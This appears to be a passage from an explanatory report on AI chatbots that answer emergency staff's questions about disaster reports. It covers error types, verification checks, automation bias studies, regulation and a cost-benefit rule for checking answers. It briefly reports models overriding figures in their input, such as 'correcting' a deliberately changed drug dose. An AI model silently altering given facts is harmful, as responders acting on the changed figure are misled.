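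Models also make simple arithmetic mistakes. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) uses a model to group the errors that other models make. One of its example summaries lists four cases of miscounting or wrongly combining a sequence of events, and two of combining levels in the wrong direction. In a disaster report, a model could make a similar mistake by adding a county's total to the totals for its towns.

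The remedy is to recalculate the figures. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of how AI agents diagnose faults in cloud computing systems, instructs reviewers to recompute totals and percentages. It gives the example of an agent that reports a 200% rise in errors when the correct figure is 20%. Reviewers score the severity of a mistake mainly by how many of the agent's conclusions it affects, rather than by its size. This approach also makes sense for emergencies, because an error of one matters far more in a count of people trapped in a building than in a count of 13,972 homes.

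### How often generated text gets the facts wrong

Recent tests suggest that factual accuracy remains a weak point in crisis reports written by language models. *OPOR-Bench* (2025) tested five models on writing reports about public reaction to crises. They averaged 2.91 to 3.10 for factual consistency, compared with 3.66 to 3.99 for combining sources and 3.93 to 4.00 for practical reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for factual consistency, and GPT-4o, the model behind the Camp Fire report, scored 2.99.

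The models did best on industrial and traffic accidents and worst on natural disasters such as wildfires and floods. *OPOR-Bench* suggests this is because accidents tend to have clear causes and structured information, such as official investigations, while information about natural disasters is more fragmented. If so, a report on a fire like the Camp Fire is harder to generate than a report on a train crash.

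Newer models still have this problem. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four automatic methods split the summaries into claims and checked them against outside sources. The human summaries scored higher by an average of 0.04 to 0.13, with the clearest advantage on claims that required reasoning or combining information, as a death toll assembled from several bulletins does. However, none of the texts were situation reports, and the human writers were not working during an emergency.

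Models sometimes override a number in their input, as Llama 4 Scout did with the date of a battle. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a model was given a deliberately changed drug dose and sometimes "corrected" it to another value.

These studies score facts in general or test one kind of failure, so they don't show whether wrong places, old dates or bad totals are the most common errors in casualty figures. Developers would have to label the errors in their own reports to find out. The answer matters because each type of error needs a different check.

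### Which check catches which error

| Error | Example | Check that can catch it | Check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong place | The whole fire's 13,972 homes given for Paradise | Compare the place with the original source | Looking for the same number in the report |
| Wrong date | The 631 missing on 15 November given as the peak | Find the highest figure among all the dated counts | Comparing the answer with a report that has the same mistake |
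| Wrong category | 18,804 structures given as homes | Compare the unit and the level of damage | Comparing only the number, place and date |
| Missing data read as zero | Six unassessed buildings given as undamaged | Confirm that assessed and unassessed buildings add up to the total | Checking only that the categories add up to 51 |
| Estimate read as a count | "At least 86" shortened to "86" | Require the qualifier to stay with the number | Looking for the same number in the report |
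| Faulty addition | 85 dead and 11 missing given as 96 deaths | Recalculate, then check for overlaps and different dates | Recalculating alone |

Checking for a wrong date requires the older figures as well as the latest one. If the database overwrites 1,276 with 196, the chatbot can still give the current number of missing people, but it can no longer correct a false claim about the peak. Developers should keep every version with its date and mark the old ones as superseded.

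Most of these checks work best before the chatbot goes live, while the software still has the original posts or bulletins and a supervisor has time to resolve a conflict.

Outside reference figures can catch some of the remaining errors. Before a disaster, a developer could load the number of homes and residents in each town into the software. Software loaded with Paradise's total of 13,091 homes would have flagged the loss of 13,972 as impossible, even if the report, the posts and the model's training data all contained the same mistake.

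The reference figure has to count the same thing as the figure being checked. Inspectors assessed 16,520 structures within the town limits, including commercial buildings and sheds. A program that used that total as its limit for homes lost would have accepted 13,972. Even the correct limit catches only impossible figures, so a false report of 12,500 homes lost would still have passed.

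## Whether emergency staff notice a wrong answer

When a wrong figure gets past every automatic check, only the officer who asked for it can catch it. Most research on how people use AI answers has studied online volunteers, though one experiment tested hospital clinicians who treat emergencies. None of these studies had staff ask questions about a disaster report.

### Automation bias

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output. For example, an officer who reads that only 85 homes flooded across Westbeck, when more did, may send too few crews. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. If the chatbot lists the hazards in Harnley but leaves out a gas leak, the officer may assume there isn't one.

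People also sometimes reject correct output from a machine, a mistake known as algorithm aversion. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. So a warning that only makes staff trust a chatbot less can also do harm.

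Good performance can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, an officer will see about 49 right answers for every wrong one, and may stop checking before a wrong one appears.

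Training may help staff notice wrong answers. Kahn and colleagues gave a target identification task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets, who had received training in AI and military decisions, were less prone to automation bias, but the study can't show that the training caused the difference.

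Experience with the task also seems to affect whether people notice a wrong answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. In those four, experts did tasks from their own field. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to review the advice carefully. Results from online participants may therefore overstate how often an experienced dispatcher would accept a wrong answer.

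### Time pressure, fatigue and fluent wording

In *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), researchers interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians and found that the clinicians worked under extreme mental load and severe time pressure, with unreliable information. A 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people under mental load are especially likely to skip their own checks.

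Time pressure may make errors worse without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate must be higher among cases where it was wrong. The experts made this error about as often with time pressure as without it, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure.

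Hurried people also tend to keep the first number they have. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, describe two earlier experiments. When participants saw an AI prediction first, those with less time were less likely to adjust enough if it was wrong. When participants decided before seeing the AI's advice, those with less time were less likely to change their answer. An officer who asks a chatbot for a count usually has no earlier estimate, so the chatbot's number becomes the starting point.

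The evidence on fatigue is weaker. NENA, the US association for emergency call staff, ran a survey with Carbyne, which sells software to call centres. NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025) says burnout had replaced staff shortages as a top concern. Exhausted staff may check less, but the survey didn't measure this.

Fluent wording may also make wrong answers harder for staff to notice, since language models usually state them without hedging. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that fluent explanations make AI output seem more credible.

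### Citations and how often people open them

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had 4,927 US adults rate search answers on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Adding references to AI answers raised trust slightly, by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale. When the researchers replaced a link with a broken or irrelevant one, trust fell by only 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant. People who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each answer, but the researchers found no evidence that they noticed the bad links.

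In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 online participants asked ChatGPT their own questions through a test website. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, and some participants received citations taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, and one raised it as much as five. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, so some apparently noticed the mismatch.

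Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. A check meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see the web address, not reading the source. When participants checked a random citation, their trust in the answer averaged 7.55 out of 10, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 average for answers without citations.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured whether people act on an AI system's answer, which trust ratings don't show. They gave 308 US adults difficult questions with two possible answers, along with a response from an AI system called Theta. Some responses had an explanation, some had links to sources, and some had both. The table shows how often participants submitted Theta's answer as their own.

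| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot, so the wrong answers were often the more plausible ones. The high acceptance rates therefore don't predict how often officers would accept a wrong count, and the differences between the rows are more useful. Sources alone reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points, but adding an explanation removed most of that gain. A short answer with a source may therefore be safer than a paragraph of supporting detail.

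Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and participants opened at least one source for about 26% of the answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source reached the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. This difference may partly reflect that people who opened sources were more careful to begin with.

If ten officers received six unfaithful answers in a shift and opened sources as often as Kim's participants did, they would check one or two of those answers. At the rate Ding and colleagues found, they would probably check at most one.

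One remedy is to show the relevant sentence from the disaster report directly under the answer, so that staff can easily compare the numbers without opening the report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone.

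### Warnings and visible contradictions

Developers could also mark the doubtful parts of an answer, but people may respond by trusting everything less. Li and Aral showed some participants answers with low-confidence text in orange and, in some cases, high-confidence text in green. This lowered trust by 0.157 points overall. People also spent about five seconds less on each answer, so the colours seem to have led them to move on rather than investigate.

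An officer who sees "20 missing" in orange may ignore the figure when it is correct or act on it when it is wrong. A warning that gave the reason for the doubt and named someone to call might work better, but none of these experiments tested one.

Participants accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Three of the twelve explanations that Theta gave for wrong answers were contradictory. In one, it answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Because so few questions had contradictory explanations, other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

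A report chatbot could use this by showing conflicts instead of silently resolving them. If the report gives two death tolls, the answer should include both, with the time of each. But the experiment also suggests that many readers will miss even an obvious conflict, so the chatbot should say outright that the figures disagree.

Another approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Mastrianni and colleagues note that it can make people reject good advice as well as bad, and that users find such systems less helpful. It also suits judgements better than factual questions, because an officer who doesn't know how many homes flooded can only guess.

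### An experiment with emergency clinicians

Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 clinicians from emergency medicine, surgery and critical care in six US health systems. Each watched 12 simulated cases of injured children and had limited time to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Three cases came with no AI support, three with a summary of the patient's information, and six with a summary and recommendations. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong and told the clinicians only that the system could make mistakes.

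The odds of a correct decision, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no support (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98), not a significant improvement. The summary alone is closer to what a report chatbot provides, since it organises information without recommending an action. The benefit of the summary alone is uncertain, but the study was too small to rule out a useful one.

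The clinicians rarely followed bad advice. In 31 of the 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, they had moved on before it appeared. They gave 34 wrong answers in the other 71, but had chosen 26 of those before the recommendation appeared. The advice can have caused at most the remaining eight errors: two where they switched to a wrong answer after seeing it, and six where they made a wrong first choice after seeing it.

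This is encouraging, but the clinicians had an advantage over an officer using a chatbot, because they heard the patient's details themselves and could form a view before any recommendation arrived. The deliberate errors were also in the recommendations, not in the patient information. An officer who asks a chatbot for a count of missing people may have nothing to compare the answer with.

In 134 of the 408 decisions with recommendations, about a third, the clinicians had moved on before the advice appeared. Similarly, if a chatbot shows an answer immediately and adds a warning when a slower checker finishes, the officer may already have passed the number on.

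### What emergency organisations use and require

Interest in AI is common among emergency services, but the published figures don't show how many use a report chatbot. Carey (December 2026) reported in *Survey* that 42% of US emergency call centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure combines centres that already use AI with those only considering it. The 740 respondents, all emergency communications professionals, wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translation, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

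*How is AI being integrated into emergency communications centers (ECCs)?* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes AI as a tool to support decisions. It advises centres to assess AI's effect on security, resilience and how well their systems work together. But a system could pass all of these checks while staff still accepted its wrong answers.

Some organisations have started using AI without a public evaluation. In November 2026, FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported that Seattle's fire department had used AI to analyse live medical emergency calls since 2023 without addressing a 2019 memo that warned of racial bias and bias against people with certain accents or disabilities. Experts called for the department to suspend the tool until it had completed a public evaluation. The tool isn't a report chatbot, but organisations could also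 start using one without a public evaluation.

Staff may also use chatbots that their employer hasn't approved. In *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, Bittle (2026) writes that most emergency management agencies don't permit generative AI, though experts believe its use is already widespread. Bittle describes a county emergency manager who asked a chatbot for a graphic of the winds that Hurricane Isaias might bring to the Alabama coast in October 2026. The manager published the graphic, but it was inaccurate, and a meteorologist spotted the problem. This incident shows that an emergency professional can miss an error that a specialist recognises, but it can't show how often this happens.

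### Measured benefits and developers' claims

The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research centre, to study how AI could help emergency managers. The resulting report, *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* by Barr, Lesperance and colleagues (2025), identifies poor data management as a cause of slow communication and weak coordination. Emergency managers told the researchers that they needed a shared picture built from live data. The report describes technologies that could help, including retrieval and ways to record where data came from. It does not cover finished applications, so it offers no evidence that a chatbot improves decisions.

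Texas A&M University is developing a tool that sorts posts about disasters by event, usefulness and type of need. According to the university's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026), the team tested the model on posts that people had labelled, but nobody has used it in an active disaster. The researchers expect the tool to reduce sorting time but have not yet shown this in the field. They also plan to add an agent that emergency staff can talk to.

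iMMAP, a humanitarian organisation, has piloted the AI Situation Room in disaster and crisis settings. The system gathers evidence, offers alternative interpretations and assigns confidence levels, while human analysts review the work at critical stages. Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner (2026), in *From Data to Decisions*, report that it can reduce mental overload and make judgements easier to trace. They work for iMMAP, so this is the developers' own account, and they give no figures. The system also differs from a chatbot that answers an officer directly, because analysts review its work.

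### Whether the law covers a tool that only informs

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, set priorities for dispatching them, or triage emergency patients. A chatbot that only tells staff what a report contains probably falls outside this list. That could change if the developer advertises it as a way to decide where to send crews first, because the Act classifies a system partly by its intended purpose. An agency that repurposes an ordinary chatbot to set dispatch priorities could take on the legal duties of a provider.

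The Act requires that high-risk systems allow effective human oversight and that the people responsible can remain aware of automation bias. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026, but a clearly labelled chatbot would meet it easily.

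A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, sets rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. It classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as health and safety. Agencies had a year to introduce safeguards for these systems, including testing before use and human oversight. Looking up a shelter would rarely meet that definition, but using a chatbot's count to decide how many federal search teams to send might. The memorandum doesn't bind the city and county centres that handle most emergencies, and CISA's guidance is only advice.

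### Two decisions with the same chatbot

Suppose a new report on the Harnley flood, dated Wednesday at 08:00, lists the high school as an open shelter and 20 people as missing in the village of Osmere. By noon, the police have found 16 of them, leaving four names on their list. One officer then asks the chatbot where to send a family, and another asks how many people are missing. The chatbot answers from the report that the family can go to the high school and that 20 people are missing.

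| | Choosing a shelter | Sending search teams |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Which shelter does the report list for Harnley?" | "How many people are missing in Osmere?" |
| Cost of an error | A family reaches a closed building and has to go elsewhere | Teams look for people who are safe, or too few teams look for people in danger |
| When the error shows | Usually when the family arrives | Possibly never, because finding nobody looks like an unsuccessful search |
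| Time to compare with the report | About ten seconds | About ten seconds, but this confirms only the morning's figure |
| Who can confirm the answer | The shelter's manager | The police officer who keeps the list |

A rough way to decide whether to check is to compare the time a check takes with the time it is likely to save. A check is worthwhile when:

p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that the check would catch the error, L is the time the error would waste, and C is the time the check takes.

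If the chatbot gives a shelter address that differs from the report 2% of the time, comparing the two catches 90% of those errors, and a wrong address wastes 30 minutes, then checking saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 30 minutes, or about 32 seconds. A ten-second look at the report is therefore worthwhile. A five-minute call to the shelter would catch more problems, including a shelter that has closed since the morning. But even if 5% of addresses were wrong and the call caught every error, it would save only 1.5 minutes on average. The call might still be worthwhile for a coach full of evacuees or a family with a sick child, because a wrong address would do them more harm.

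Suppose the officer sends one search team for every five missing people. With the old count, the officer sends four teams instead of one. If the three extra teams each spend two hours searching, the error wastes six team-hours, or 360 minutes. A five-minute call to the police is then worthwhile if its chance of finding an error is more than 5 / 360, or about 1.4%. A four-hour-old count of missing people is much more likely than that to have changed.

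The formula does not account for the risk of a death, which no amount of saved time would make up for. If the list had grown from 20 to 40, the officer would send too few teams. That risk is a reason to call, but the first team can leave at once while the officer confirms how many more to send.

The chatbot can be useful in both cases if it answers them differently. For the shelter, it can give the address with the report's sentence underneath. For the search, it should begin by saying how old the count is and give the phone number of the officer who keeps the list. This would save staff time in finding the right person without encouraging them to rely on an old count.

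### The cost of having no tool

Staff who look up figures without a chatbot can also make mistakes, so a fair comparison would not assume that they work perfectly. The search also takes time: reading a 3,000-word report takes about 12 minutes at 240 words a minute. The Town of Paradise's housing plan shows how easily people confuse figures even without time pressure. In the experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, clinicians without AI support were right in about 56% of their decisions, though many of the cases were borderline.

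The fairest comparison for a chatbot is an ordinary search box, because few officers would read the whole report to find one shelter. Searching for "shelter" takes seconds and shows the original sentence. A chatbot has a clearer advantage when the officer and the report use different words, such as "deaths" and "fatalities", or when the answer combines several paragraphs, although combined answers are also harder to check.

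No study described here compares these options for emergency staff using a situation report. Ask ReliefWeb's promised reduction from hours to seconds is a vendor's estimate. Interviewees in *From 911 to Hospital* described information getting worse as it passed between people, but the study did not measure how often people misread a figure. It is therefore unclear whether a chatbot would prevent more errors than it caused.

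An emergency exercise could provide the missing evidence. Three groups of staff could work with the same report, one using a chatbot, one a search box and one a printed copy. Researchers would plant errors in the report and in the chatbot's answers, then record how long each decision took and how many wrong figures staff acted on. The chatbot should give many correct answers before its first wrong one, because staff who have just learned to trust it may be the least likely to notice the error.
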